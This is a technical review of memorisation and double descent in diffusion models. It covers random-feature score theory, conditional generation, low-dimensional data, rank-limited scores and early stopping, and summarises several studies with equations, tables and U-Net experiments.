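George and colleagues model the score at diffusion time t as

s(x) = (1/√p) A φ(Θx).

This is the earlier random-feature model with d outputs instead of one, and the rows of Θ are the random weights θ_j. Training fits the d × p matrix A, separately at each t, by minimising

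(1/(dnm)) ∑_i ∑_j ‖√h_t s(a_t x_i + √h_t z_ij) + z_ij‖² + (h_t λ/(dp)) ‖A‖².

Each example x_i appears with m noise vectors z_ij. Every coordinate of the score has its own row of A, so fitting A means solving d ridge regressions on the same inputs, each with p coefficients and nm data points.

In the basic case the data are Gaussian with identity covariance. The noised data then have identity covariance too, and the true score at x is −x. The test error below is the squared difference per coordinate between the learned and true scores on new noised examples. A model that always outputs zero has a test error of 1.

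### From the losses to resolvent traces

Collect the features of all nm noised examples in a p × nm matrix F and their noise vectors in a d × nm matrix Z. The minimiser is

A/√p = −(1/√h_t) (ZFᵀ/nm) R, with R = (FFᵀ/nm + λI)⁻¹.

The minimised loss, including the penalty, is 1 − Tr[ZFᵀRFZᵀ]/(d(nm)²). The test error contains R twice, with the population covariance of the features in between. If φ has mean zero, Gaussian equivalence replaces that covariance with μ₁²ΘΘᵀ + v²I. Adding a small multiple of either term to FFᵀ/nm and differentiating with respect to its coefficient gives the corresponding product of two resolvents, as in the derivation of the two-point equivalent.

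Noised copies of the same image need extra care, because the nonlinear parts of their features are correlated. The variance v² splits into a part v₀² that all copies of an image share and a part v₁² that differs from copy to copy. For a ReLU at t = 0.1, v² = 0.091 splits into v₀² = 0.057 and v₁² = 0.034. With unlimited noise draws, FFᵀ/nm becomes

GGᵀ/n + h_t μ₁² ΘΘᵀ + v₁² I, with G = a_t μ₁ ΘXᵀ + v₀Ω,

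where X has the training examples as rows and Ω is a p × n matrix of independent Gaussian noise. The term v₁²I adds to the ridge λ.

George and colleagues calculate the traces with linear pencils. For m = ∞ their system reduces to two equations for two positive numbers ξ and η:

ξ(v₁² + λ + v₀²η) + 1 − 1/D = p/d,

v₀²ξ + a_t²k = (n/d)(1/η − 1),

with D = 1 + μ₁²ξ(h_t + a_t²η) and k = μ₁²ξ/D.

The learned score, averaged over training sets and random weights, is −kx. The true score is −x, so k should be 1. The squared bias is (1 − k)², and the variance can be computed from derivatives of k. Without ridge regularisation, the training loss is 1 − h_t k.

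### One noise draw or unlimited draws

With m = 1, the problem is ordinary random-feature regression with targets −z/√h_t. As with the linear denoiser, the part of the target that the best prediction does not capture acts as label noise, so the earlier formulas apply with τ² = a_t²/h_t per coordinate, which is 4.5 at t = 0.1.

The table gives the results for ReLU features with n = 10d, t = 0.1 and no ridge.

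| p/n | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 10 | unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test error, m = 1 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 4.68 | infinite | 5.02 | 0.97 | 0.46 |
| Test error, m = ∞ | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 1.49 | 3.97 | 13.4 | 20.4 |
| Training loss, m = ∞ | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0 |

With one draw, the error peaks at p = n and then falls to its lowest value. With unlimited draws, the error keeps rising with the width instead of peaking. The true score has an average training loss of a_t² = 0.82, so a model with a lower training loss is overfitting.

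George and colleagues place the change from generalisation to memorisation at p = n, where the test error rises rapidly in their curves for t = 0.01. The example here uses a higher noise level, and the error rises more gradually, starting well before p = n. They find that more noise draws help when p < n and hurt when p > n. The table shows the same pattern except just above p = n, where the m = 1 peak still dominates. Their simulations with d = 100 show the same trend at intermediate m, and by m = 100 the errors are close to the prediction for m = ∞.

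As p grows without bound, the equations for m = ∞ give k = 1/h_t and a test error of a_t⁴/h_t². For any sample size, this error is 20 at t = 0.1 and about 2,450 at t = 0.01.

The value k = 1/h_t comes from comparing two noised copies of the same image. The image cancels in their difference, so the inputs differ by √h_t(z − z′) and the targets by −(z − z′)/√h_t. A slope of −1/h_t fits these pairs exactly, but the pairs contain no information about how images vary. With m = 1 there are no such pairs. In the example above, k at unlimited width is 0.96 for m = 1, 2.1 for m = 2, 4.1 for m = 8 and 5.5 for m = ∞.

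A score of −x/h_t treats the whole input as noise, so the widest model removes everything from a new noised image and returns the mean image. It removes only the noise from a noised training image, because its training loss is zero.

### Tests of copying

George and colleagues define memorisation as closeness of the learned score to the empirical score. The training loss measures this closeness only around the training images. On new images the two scores differ. At t = 0.1 the empirical score has a test error of about 45, compared with 20 for the widest random-feature model. A small training loss is therefore not enough to predict where a sampler starting from pure noise will end.

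To test behaviour near training examples on Gaussian data, they noised a random training example to t = 0.1, ran the sampler from there, and counted a retrieval if the result was at least three times closer to its nearest training example than to the second nearest. With m = 50, retrieval was frequent for n < p and absent for n > p, and it became less frequent as m decreased. So a wide model pulls a nearby sample back to a training example, but the test does not measure how often samples get that close.

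They also trained U-Nets of two sizes on subsets of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST for 4,000 epochs (passes through the training set) and looked for near-copies among 2,000 generated images. Copying increased with the size of the network relative to n and, in overparameterised networks, with m. The experiment shows the direction of the effect, but two sizes are too few to locate a threshold.

### Where the rise starts and where the peak lies

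Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026), in *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, solve the random-feature model for any finite m. They use the replica method, and the results match their simulations. For weak regularisation they find three ranges of width:

- For p < n, the test loss falls as p grows and depends on neither n nor m.
- For n < p < nm, it rises and depends only on p/n.
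- At p = nm it peaks, then descends to a plateau above its earlier minimum.

The peak lies where the model can first fit every training target. Its matrix A has pd free entries, and each of the nm noised examples imposes d equations, one per coordinate, so the number of entries equals the number of equations at p = nm.

The start of the rise depends on the number of distinct images, since additional noise draws do not show the model how images vary. A linear version of the model makes this explicit. As Farghly, Dupuis and colleagues (2026) show in *Benign Overfitting Does Not Occur in Diffusion Models*, for unlimited noise draws and n < p < d, with n much smaller than d, the test error is approximately

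((p − n)/d) · a_t⁴/h_t² + (1 − p/d).

Once p exceeds n, the training images do not vary along p − n directions in feature space, and the model treats all variation along those directions as noise. Each additional feature reduces the approximation error by 1/d but adds an error of a_t⁴/(h_t²d). The total error therefore rises with p whenever a_t² > h_t, which holds for t below 0.35.

### U-Nets trained on faces

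Urfin and colleagues tested the two thresholds on U-Nets with 29,000 to 240 million parameters. They trained the networks for two million steps, without explicit regularisation, on 512 to 8,192 grey-scale CelebA faces of 32 by 32 pixels (d = 1,024). Each image kept the same m noise vectors throughout training.

For a U-Net, the total number of parameters should be compared with the number of equations, nmd. With n = 2,048, m = 8 and d = 1,024, there are about 16.8 million equations. The test loss peaked when the network had about this many parameters, where the training loss became very small. In larger networks, the test loss fell to a plateau above its earlier minimum, and the plateau was higher at lower noise. Increasing n or m moved the peak to larger networks. Urfin and colleagues do not expect this match between parameters and equations to hold in general, because the targets are strongly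 correlated and convolutional layers reuse the same weights across the image.

They also measured bias and variance at n = 2,048 and m = 4, using ten models trained on separate sets of faces. As the networks grew past the peak, the variance fell, as it does in ordinary regression. The bias started to increase before the peak and remained high in the largest networks. The random-feature theory gives a similar pattern, except that its bias rises steadily to a plateau, while the U-Nets' bias has its own peak. In the table's example with m = ∞, the squared bias is 0.02 at p = 0.2n, 0.35 at p = n and 11 at p = 10n.

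Nobody knows the true score of face images, so the measured U-Net bias includes an unknown constant. To check whether this matters, Urfin and colleagues trained small networks on a mixture of two Gaussians, whose score they could calculate. Bias and variance followed the same curves, and the peak was again close to nmd parameters.

### Why overfitting is harmful here

In regression, double descent usually ends well, because among all exact fits, training selects a smooth one with small coefficients. Urfin and colleagues argue that the same preference operates in diffusion models and causes the damage, which they call malign overfitting. Their argument has four steps:

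1. The training loss covers nm noised examples, and a large enough model can fit them all in many ways.
2. Training without explicit regularisation selects a fit that also works for new noise on the same training images. The loss on such data, which they call the empirical test loss, becomes very small in large models.
3. Up to a constant, the empirical test loss is the squared distance between the learned score and the empirical score, averaged over noised training images. The constant vanishes in high dimension unless n grows faster than any power of d.
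4. The empirical score differs from the true score, and using it sends generation back to the training images.

The model therefore generalises to new noise but not to new images. A small model's bias is an approximation error that falls as the model grows, whereas a large model's bias comes from minimising the wrong loss and cannot be removed by adding capacity.

The third step is an identity, and the fourth is a known property of the empirical score. The second step is the empirical one, and it holds in the random-feature model and the trained U-Nets, but it could fail for an architecture that adapts poorly to new noise. It applies only weakly at m = 1, where every training pair differs in both image and noise. At this value of m, overfitting is benign in the random-feature model, but additional copies already have a visible effect at m = 2.

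Farghly and colleagues explain the contrast with regression differently, by considering the directions missing from the training set. In ridgeless linear regression, the smallest-norm fit sets its coefficients to zero in those directions, which adds little error if the data hardly vary there. In denoising with unlimited noise draws, the noise covers every direction, so there is only one minimiser and no smallest-norm fit to select. Selecting the smallest norm would not help anyway, because the true score is steepest in the directions where the data vary least.

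### A limit for every architecture

The main result of Farghly and colleagues does not depend on the model. It starts from the fact that no function can be close to two distant targets. Any fixed function has a squared distance from the empirical score on noised training data and a squared distance from the true score on noised new data. Averaged over training sets, these two add up to at least half the squared distance between the scores. For smooth data distributions, the distance between the scores grows without bound as the noise goes to zero.

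Their theorem extends this to functions learned from the data. Suppose the training loss averages over all noise draws and over times from ε to T, with a weight that does not decrease with t. Suppose also that the data have finite second moments and that T and d are large. If the learned score is close to both the empirical and the true score, then for constant weight and small ε,

n ≥ (8√(dh_ε))^(−d′/2),

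where d′ is the intrinsic dimension of the data, such as the dimension of the surface that contains them. The required sample size therefore grows exponentially with d′. If the times extend to ε = 0 and the weight does not vanish there, no sample size is enough.

Farghly and colleagues conclude that benign overfitting will not occur in most practical settings, where ε is typically between 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁵. But with the theorem's constants, the bound is uninformative at those values for ordinary images. At d = 3,072 and ε = 10⁻⁵, the expression in brackets is about 2, so the bound requires less than one image. It becomes informative only for ε below about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶. At ε = 10⁻⁷ and d′ = 20, it requires about ten million images.

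Their experiments give better evidence about practice. They trained U-Nets of increasing width to convergence on a subset of CIFAR-10. As width increased, the test error fell and then rose, and the generated images went from poor to good to exact copies of training images.

The theorem also does not apply to models that fit only a finite number of noise draws, so it is compatible with the benign overfitting that George and colleagues found at m = 1.

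### Large models with regularisation

Larger models can still perform better when the ridge is tuned. In the random-feature theory, Urfin and colleagues tuned it separately for each width at n = 8d and m = 16, and the peak and the plateau disappeared, with the test loss falling steadily as the model grew. In the table's example with m = ∞, the best ridge lowers the test error at unlimited width from 20.4 to 0.04, compared with 0.35 at the best width without a ridge.

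Early stopping had the same effect on the U-Nets. When Urfin and colleagues stopped each run at its lowest test loss, that loss decreased steadily with the number of parameters. Every overparameterised network stopped this way had a lower test loss than any smaller network trained to the end.

Urfin and colleagues also measured image quality by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the features of generated and real images and is lower for better images. The FID of the early-stopped networks still rose and fell with size, instead of following the same smooth curve. In one network at the start of the rise, the FID was still improving after the test loss had reached its minimum, so the two criteria give different stopping times. Urfin and colleagues suspect that stopping at the lowest FID would remove the rise and fall, but they did not test this across sizes. FID is also a risky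 criterion, because a model that copies its training set scores well.

With regularisation, more noise draws become an advantage. For early-stopped U-Nets trained on 16,384 faces, the test loss and the FID both improved as the number of draws, m, increased. Both then levelled off, the test loss at about m = 16.

Ordinary training already provides some regularisation, because a single network usually handles all noise levels. Farghly and colleagues analyse the extreme case of a linear score that does not depend on t. In a direction missing from the training set, the score's slope depends on the average noise variance instead of the variance at the current level, so it stays bounded as t goes to zero. At small t this is equivalent to adding a ridge. They also trained U-Nets without a time input on a range of noise levels starting at t = 0.1. Widening the range raised the training error at t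 = 0.1, while the test error first fell and then rose, so sharing a network across too wide a range is harmful.

### Why only some experiments find a peak

The published results on double descent in diffusion models that seem to conflict come from studies with different values of m, the number of noise draws per training example. George and colleagues found a peak at m = 1 and none at m = ∞. Sonthalia and Nadakuditi also found a peak with one draw per example, in linear denoisers. According to Urfin and colleagues, Marion and Wu saw no peak in the test loss as they enlarged U-Nets trained on CIFAR-10, but they drew fresh noise at every step, which corresponds to very large m. The U-shaped curves of Farghly and colleagues are also for unlimited draws. At finite m the peak lies at p = nm, so reaching it takes a larger p as m grows, while the rise that starts near p = n remains.

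In ordinary training, m is roughly the number of times the model sees each image, about 2,000 for a standard model on CIFAR-10. With n = 50,000 images and d = 3,072, the peak at nmd parameters would be at about 300 billion. This is only a rough guide, because real training uses each noised copy once, while the theory assumes that the model fits a fixed set of copies to convergence. But ordinary networks are far smaller than this, so experiments with fresh noise would show only the rise towards the peak.

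## Conditional generation, low-dimensional data and rank limits

The random-feature models in the last section generate from noise alone. Many image generators also take a condition, such as a text prompt or a low-resolution copy of the target image. The condition gives the model some information about the clean image, which changes how soon a wide model starts copying training images and what errors it makes on new inputs.

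### One training image per condition

*Memorization and Malign Generalization in Conditional Diffusion Models with Random Features* (Kim and Lee, 2026) adds a condition y to the random-feature score model and solves it in the proportional limit, with unlimited noise draws. The training set has n pairs (x_i, y_i), and no two images share a condition. Captions in a text-to-image dataset come close to this, unlike class labels, which many images share.

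When each condition y_i has only one training image x_i, the exact minimiser of the training loss returns x_i for every noised input given y_i, even at high noise. The training loss is, up to the factor h_t, the squared distance between the learned score and the empirical score given by this minimiser, so a small loss at all noise levels forces the samples for y_i towards x_i.

The images in the data model are

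x = cUy + ξ,

where y has d_y independent standard Gaussian coordinates and U is a d × d_y matrix with orthonormal columns. The residual ξ is independent Gaussian noise, with variance 1 − c² in the d_y directions that the condition describes and variance 1 in the others. The covariance of x is the identity for every c and d_y, so a better condition does not change the images themselves. If d_y = d, the condition is a noisy copy of the whole image, as in denoising. If c = 1, it gives some coordinates exactly and says nothing about the rest, an idealised form of super-resolution (producing a sharp image from a coarse one). The signal-to-noise ratio of the condition is the variance of x that it explains, divided by the variance that it leaves.

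### An accurate mean without variation

Let x̂ be the denoiser's output for a noised image and its condition. Kim and Lee split its error on new pairs into two parts:

(1/d) E‖x̂ − x‖² = conditional-mean error + residual error.

The conditional-mean error is the squared distance between the true mean cUy and the average of x̂ over all images and noise for a fixed condition. The residual error compares the variation of x̂ around its average with the variation of x around cUy.

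At n = 32d and t = 0.01, the total test loss for a strong condition peaks near p = n and then falls, as in benign overfitting. Beyond the peak, the conditional-mean error falls, but the residual error rises or stays level, and the variance of x̂ within a condition drops well below that of the true denoiser. Kim and Lee call this combination malign generalization.

As the width grows without bound, the variance within a condition vanishes. The conditional-mean error approaches that of an ordinary ridge regression of x on y, with penalty

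2 (d_y/n) v₀²/μ₁².

Here v₀² is again the nonlinear feature variance that all noised copies of an example share. It acts as a ridge, as the identity term does in El Karoui's expansion of the kernel matrix. The factor 2 appears because the condition supplies only half the variance of each feature's input.

In the denoising case with a signal-to-noise ratio of 16, for example, the residual variance is 1/17 ≈ 0.059 per coordinate. With n = 32d and t = 0.01, the true denoiser has an error of 0.015, and its outputs for one condition have variance 0.044. The infinitely wide model has a conditional-mean error of only 0.002, but its outputs for one condition do not vary, so its total error is 0.061. Dividing the noised image by a_t would give an error of 0.020.

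The derivation assumes Gaussian equivalence rather than proving it for this model. In simulations with d = 256, the median deviation from the formulas is below 3%, although the variance of the widest models exceeds the prediction by up to 17%.

### Why the output stops depending on the noisy input

All noised copies of x_i have the same target, x_i. A denoiser can fit them all only if its output hardly changes when the noise changes. Kim and Lee turn this into an exact identity. Write s for the learned score and r = √h_t s + z for the residual on a training input. At the least-squares minimum without a ridge, the residual is uncorrelated with the fitted output, so

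training loss = E‖r‖²/d = E[r·z]/d = 1 + √h_t E[s·z]/d.

Gaussian integration by parts replaces E[s·z] with √h_t times the average trace of the derivative of s. Since a_t x̂ = x_t + h_t s, the result is

training loss = (a_t/d) × average of Tr(∂x̂/∂x_t) over the training inputs.

The training loss is thus a_t times the average slope of the denoiser with respect to its noisy input. If the denoiser is linear in x_t, this slope is the same everywhere, so when the training loss is zero, the output depends only on the condition.

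In the random-feature model, a flat response near the training images extends to new ones, because the slope of the linear part determines the training loss. This need not hold for a general network. The nonlinear part of the random-feature model still fits each training image, but its effect on new inputs vanishes as the width grows. The model therefore returns a stored image for a training condition and a single estimate of the mean for a new condition. If this happens at every noise level, a deterministic sampler produces that estimate from every starting noise.

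The unconditional model fails similarly, since at infinite width it returns the mean of all the images. The condition receives no added noise, so regression on it behaves like ordinary regression and can still overfit benignly.

### Why informative conditions bring copying sooner

When n and p are both much larger than d, the training loss is approximately the average over directions of

a_t²ρs / (h_t + a_t²ρs),

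where s now denotes the variance that the condition leaves in a direction. The number ρ is the fraction of the training examples that the features leave unfitted. It depends on p/n, the noise level and the activation, but not on the condition. A more informative condition lowers s and hence the training loss at every width.

For tanh features at t = 0.01 and p = 2n, ρ is about 0.034. The training loss is then 0.09 in the denoising example with signal-to-noise ratio 16, and 0.63 if the condition carries no information. In the second case, reaching a loss of 0.09 would require a width of about 19n.

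Part of this effect comes from the definition of copying. When the condition determines most of an image, even the true denoiser's output is close to the training image. Kim and Lee point out that in the super-resolution model, the ratio of the training loss to the true score's loss does not depend on how many coordinates the condition reveals. They use the training loss rather than this ratio because tests for copying compare whole images. In the denoising model, a better condition also lowers the ratio.

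### Denoising and super-resolution of faces

Kim and Lee tested these predictions on U-Nets that generate 32 × 32 greyscale CelebA faces. The condition was either the face with added noise or the face averaged down to a coarser grid. They trained on 32,768 images for 200,000 steps and counted a sample as a copy if its nearest training image was at least three times closer than the second nearest. The table gives the share of copies among samples generated from training conditions by networks with a base width of 32 channels.

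| Condition | Strong | Medium | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy face (noise level 0.1, 0.4, 2) | 97% | 45% | 3% |
| Coarse face (8×8, 4×4, 2×2 pixels) | 91% | 19% | 0% |

For the 8×8 condition, the share rises from 12% at 16 channels to 99% at 64. With a quarter of the data, copying starts at smaller widths.

Fewer than 0.2% of samples for new conditions were copies, except for the 2×2 condition at the largest width, where 1.9% were, probably because four pixel values do not distinguish a new face well from the training faces. But samples for the same new condition became more alike as the networks grew. In the runs with less data, their variance fell by one to two orders of magnitude between 16 and 128 channels, except under the two weakest conditions, where it fell less. Samples for a new 8×8 condition look nearly identical.

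Nobody knows the true variance of faces with a given coarse version, so the experiment does not measure the shortfall directly. But that variance is the same for every network, so most of these networks must produce the wrong amount of variation. The accuracy of the mean is harder to judge because Kim and Lee compared the average of 64 samples with the original face, which also differs from the true conditional mean. This error peaked mildly near the onset of copying and then fell, as in the theory, but for the 2×2 condition with less data it was still rising at the largest width.

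The U-Nets receive the condition as an extra input channel, whereas text-to-image models usually receive it through attention layers. Text-to-image training sets also contain duplicate images and captions, which the theory leaves out.

### The score near a low-dimensional subspace

In the super-resolution model, the images that match one condition vary in only d − d_y directions. Many researchers think that natural images as a whole similarly lie close to a curved surface, or manifold, of much lower dimension than the number of pixels. The simplest such manifold is a flat subspace of dimension D.

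Ventura, Achilli and colleagues (2024), in *Manifolds, Random Matrices and Spectral Gaps*, study how the Jacobian of the true score for such data, the matrix of its derivatives with respect to the input, changes with the noise level σ. For Gaussian data, the Jacobian is −(Σ + σ²I)⁻¹. Multiplied by −σ², it has eigenvalue σ²/(s + σ²) in a direction with variance s, which is the fraction of the input that the ideal denoiser removes in that direction. This fraction is 1 in the d − D directions perpendicular to the subspace and smaller within it. A gap in the sorted eigenvalues therefore shows the dimension of the data.

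For a random subspace, the width of the gap follows from the Marchenko–Pastur law. If the data are x = Fg, where g is a standard Gaussian vector and F is a d × D matrix of independent Gaussian entries with variance 1/D, the law gives a smallest variance within the subspace of (√(d/D) − 1)². For D = d/2, this is 0.17, and the gap is 0.15 at σ² = 1 and 0.94 at σ² = 0.01.

Directions with different variances also separate, but only temporarily as the noise level falls. Suppose some directions have variance 1 and others 0.01. At σ² = 10, the ideal denoiser removes 91% of the input in the high-variance directions and 99.9% in the low-variance ones. The difference is largest at σ² = 0.1, the geometric mean of the two variances, where the fractions are 9% and 91%. At σ² = 0.0001, both fractions are 1% or less.

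Ventura and colleagues divide generation into three phases on this basis:

- At high noise, the score treats all directions alike.
- At intermediate noise, it distinguishes directions by their variance, and the samples spread over the subspace in the right proportions.
- At low noise, it mainly pushes samples onto the subspace.

The gaps open and close gradually, so the phases have no sharp boundaries. Models trained by maximum likelihood can fit the manifold without matching how the data are distributed on it. The order of the phases could explain why diffusion models avoid this known failure, since they determine the distribution on the manifold before the pull towards it becomes dominant.

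A network trained on 100-dimensional Gaussian data with 30 strong directions and 10 weak ones showed the predicted gaps, and the gap for the strong directions opened first. In networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CelebA, the spectrum is flat at high noise and develops a drop at low noise. For MNIST, the final drop indicates about 100 dimensions. The intermediate gaps are much less distinct, especially for CIFAR-10, as expected if the variances form a continuous range.

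The image results are only weak evidence for a manifold. As the noise falls, the values of σ²/(s + σ²) go from nearly equal to widely spread for any data with very unequal variances. Only the drop that remains at the lowest noise suggests missing dimensions, and directions with a tiny but positive variance would produce the same drop until σ² fell below that variance.

### Learning curves for low-dimensional data

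George and Macris (2026), in *Asymptotic Learning Curves for Diffusion Models with Random Features Score*, study how well the random-feature model learns the score of data that lie in a low-dimensional subspace. If the data have variance 1 in every direction of the subspace, the true score is −x_t along the subspace and −x_t/h_t perpendicular to it.

Memorisation makes the score wrong only along the subspace. Near a training image x_i, the empirical score is −(x_t − a_t x_i)/h_t. Since x_i has no component perpendicular to the subspace, this score is exactly right in the perpendicular directions. The infinitely wide model of the last section has the score −x_t/h_t in every direction. Its score error (the squared distance from the true score, which the last section called the test error) would therefore be a_t⁴/h_t² times D/d. At t = 0.1 and D = d/10, this is 2 instead of 20.

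For n = 10d and very low noise, a narrow model captures the steep perpendicular component poorly. Near p = n, the score error rises quickly, as it does for data that fill the whole space. Beyond that point, the error perpendicular to the subspace falls with width, while the error parallel to it grows. If D is small, the perpendicular error initially falls by more than the parallel error grows, so the total error falls again. At very large widths, the parallel error dominates and the total rises.

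George and Macris also calculate how many examples the model, at a width of 1,000d, needs to bring h_t² times the score error below a fixed threshold. In their numerical solutions, this number grows roughly in proportion to D rather than d, but they do not prove that it must. Earlier work on the empirical score had found exponential growth with D.

The benefit shrinks when the subspace is curved. George and Macris curve it by applying the function 0.975x + 0.223(x² − 1)/√2 to each coordinate, which makes 5% of the variance nonlinear, and the second fall in the error begins to disappear. By Gaussian equivalence, the nonlinear part of the data acts like independent noise of variance 0.05 in every direction. At t = 0.001, the best slope for a linear score perpendicular to the subspace is about 500 for the flat data but only about 19 for the curved data. A network that learns its features might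 still find the curved surface, so the result shows a limit of random features and does not imply that curvature makes low-dimensional data hard for every model.

### Limiting the rank of the score

Many image networks compress their input to fewer numbers and expand it again. George and Macris (2026), in *Denoising Score Matching in Diffusion Models*, study an idealised version of such a bottleneck. Their score model is

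s(x_t) = −x_t + Aφ(x_t),

where φ(x_t) lists the p random features and the trained matrix A has rank at most r. The first term is a skip connection, which passes the input straight to the output. It already gives the correct score along a subspace with unit variance. Perpendicular to the subspace, the correct slope is −1/h_t = −1 − a_t²/h_t, so A has to supply the remaining −a_t²/h_t in d − D directions. A rank of d − D is therefore enough.

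**Finding the best matrix.** Let M be the average of φφᵀ over all noised training inputs, and let A₀ be the least-squares solution without a rank limit. The training loss of any other A is

loss(A₀) + (h_t/d) ‖(A − A₀)M^(1/2)‖².

Multiplying A by the invertible matrix M^(1/2) does not change its rank, so the problem is to find the closest matrix of rank r to A₀M^(1/2). By the Eckart–Young theorem, we obtain this matrix from the singular value decomposition of A₀M^(1/2) by keeping the r largest singular values and setting the others to zero. Multiplying the result by M^(−1/2) gives A. Adding the next direction, with singular value ς, lowers the training loss by h_t ς²/d.

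The procedure ranks directions by their benefit on the training data, which may differ from their benefit on new data. With unlimited data and a linear correction, the two are the same. Each of the first d − D directions then lowers both losses by a_t⁴/d, and increasing the rank further has no effect. At t = 0.01 and D = 0.3d, the loss falls from 0.97 at rank zero to 0.29 at rank r = 0.7d.

If there are fewer training images than subspace dimensions (n < D), the images do not vary in D − n directions of the subspace. The fit treats these directions as perpendicular to the subspace, and truncation does not separate them from the truly perpendicular ones. For a linear correction, each truly perpendicular direction lowers the test loss by a_t⁴/d, while each mistaken one raises it by a_t⁴/(h_t d). At t = 0.01, one mistaken direction cancels the benefit of about fifty correct ones. A rank limit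 alone therefore gives little protection when the sample is too small. In the random-feature theory with D = 0.69d and n = 0.5d, the test loss increases over the whole range of ranks.

George and Macris also trained three-layer networks with a bottleneck of size r on points from a sphere inside a D-dimensional subspace, at t = 0.01. The training loss fell with r in every setting. With n > D, the test loss fell until r = d − D and then abruptly levelled off or rose. More data largely removed the rise for small D but not for larger D. With n < D, there was no abrupt change at r = d − D.

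The lines r = d − D and n = D are only approximate boundaries. For some values of n/d and D/d, extra rank is harmful even when r < d − D and n > D. Sampling error is one likely cause. When n = 2D, the smallest sample variance within the subspace is 0.09 instead of 1 under the Marchenko–Pastur law, so the fit treats some real variation largely as noise.

The useful rank also depends on the skip connection. If the skip connection were −x_t/h_t instead of −x_t, it would be correct perpendicular to the subspace, and A would need to correct only the D directions along it. If MNIST digits filled a flat 100-dimensional subspace of their 784-dimensional pixel space, the required rank would be 684 with −x_t and 100 with −x_t/h_t.

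## Training time and the distribution that is generated

Limiting the rank of a score model does little to prevent memorization when the training set is small. Stopping training early works better, because a wide model learns the covariance of the data long before it fits individual images.

### Early stopping as a ridge

When gradient descent minimises a least-squares loss from zero with very small steps, stopping at training time T is much like using ridge regression with penalty λ = 1/T. Along an eigenvector of Σ̂ with eigenvalue s, gradient descent reaches a fraction 1 − e^(−sT) of its final coefficient by time T, and ridge regression reaches a fraction s/(s + λ) of the same coefficient. With λ = 1/T, both fractions are close to sT when sT is small and close to 1 when sT is large, and they never differ by more than about 0.2.

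A linear denoiser learns a direction with variance s at rate s + σ² instead of s, where σ² is the noise variance. Linear diffusion models therefore learn high-variance directions first, as Wang and Pehlevan (2025) describe in *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics*. This spectral bias weakens as the noise increases. A direction with variance 1 is learned about 50 times faster than one with variance 0.01 when σ² = 0.01, but only about 10% faster when σ² = 10.

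A linear model trained to convergence is still a ridge regression with penalty σ². More flexible models can keep lowering the training loss by fitting each image separately.

### Two training times in face models

Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, measured when this starts to matter. They used stochastic gradient descent to train U-Nets on 128 to 32,768 grey-scale CelebA faces of 32 by 32 pixels. They identified copies with the nearest-neighbour test that Kim and Lee used.

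A network with 4 million parameters reached its best FID after about 100,000 steps, whatever the size of the training set. It produced copies of training images only after about 300n steps, where n is the number of training images. With 1,024 faces, none of its samples were copies at 190,000 steps, but 47% were at 1.62 million. With fewer than about 330 faces, 300n is less than 100,000, so copying starts before FID reaches its best value.

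The training and test losses separated before the first copies appeared. The time of this separation also grew in proportion to n.

Repetition alone does not explain these results. With 512 images per step, a network has seen each image about 150,000 times after 300n steps, whatever n is, so the onset of copying might have depended only on how often each image was repeated. Bonnaire and colleagues therefore also trained networks on the whole training set at every step, with n between 128 and 512. After a given number of steps, these networks had all seen each of their images equally often, but the number of steps before copying began still grew in proportion to n.

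Widening the network from 1 million to 16 million parameters shortened both times by about the same factor, so training has to stop sooner for a larger network.

At n = 32,768, the test loss stayed close to the training loss for 11 million steps. The network might still copy with longer training, because this run was only slightly longer than 300n, or 9.8 million steps. Most practical training uses the Adam optimiser, which needs far fewer steps. Bonnaire and colleagues found the same two stages with Adam on a mixture of two Gaussians in eight dimensions, and the time before copying was again proportional to n.

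### Why the second time grows with n

The random-feature score model of George and colleagues gives an explanation. With unlimited noise draws, its training depends on the p × p matrix of average feature products. Gradient descent learns an eigenvector of this matrix in a time inversely proportional to the eigenvalue. Bonnaire and colleagues calculate the spectrum when n and p are both many times d and p > n:

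- d large eigenvalues, of order p/d, come from the linear part of the features. Learning them lowers the training and test losses together.
- n smaller eigenvalues lie between v₁² + v₀²(√(p/n) − 1)² and v₁² + v₀²(√(p/n) + 1)². Learning them lowers the training loss and raises the test loss.
- The remaining eigenvalues equal v₁² and affect neither loss.

As before, v₀² is the nonlinear feature variance that all noised copies of an image share, and v₁² is the part that differs between copies. The large eigenvalues are about μ₁²p/d. When p is much larger than n, the n smaller ones are close to v₀²p/n. Overfitting therefore takes longer than learning by a factor of about

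(μ₁²/v₀²) · (n/d),

which does not depend on the width. For ReLU features at t = 0.1, this is 4.4n/d. (The theorem assumes an odd activation such as tanh, but using ReLU only adds one outlying eigenvalue.)

In the face experiments, d = 1,024, so the ratio of 300n steps to 100,000 steps is about 3n/d. The close agreement is partly luck, because the experimental ratio uses the time when copying starts rather than the time when overfitting starts. Bonnaire and colleagues also kept the image size fixed, so their U-Net experiments test the dependence on n but not on d.

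### Three stages in a kernel model

Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues follow a kernel score model throughout training. Such a model describes a very wide network whose weights barely move during training, so its features stay fixed. They train a separate model at each noise level, with unlimited noise draws and n proportional to d.

Because the kernel linearises in high dimension, the learned score is linear on new inputs. Near a training image x_i, the nonlinear part of the kernel adds an offset b_i, which is the same for all noised copies of that image. The ridge version of the model shows what these offsets do. For one output coordinate, the fit on noised copies of x_i has the form wᵀx_t + b_i. The image contributes a_t wᵀx_i to this, and the offset can cancel that contribution. The offset minimises

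(a_t wᵀx_i + b_i)² + (λ/c) b_i²,

where, for isotropic data and a kernel function k, c = (d/n)(k(a_t²) − a_t²). The minimum is λ/(λ + c) times (a_t wᵀx_i)². The variance of the images therefore enters the fit of w at only a fraction λ/(λ + c) of its true size. Along a sample eigenvector with eigenvalue s, the learned score is

−x_t / [h_t + λ + a_t² s λ/(λ + c)].

In their units of training time, early stopping corresponds to λ = d/T. As T grows, λ tends to zero, the term containing s vanishes, and the score approaches −x_t/h_t. This score treats the whole input as noise, as in the infinitely wide random-feature model. In ordinary kernel regression, by contrast, the nonlinear part of the kernel acts as a helpful ridge penalty.

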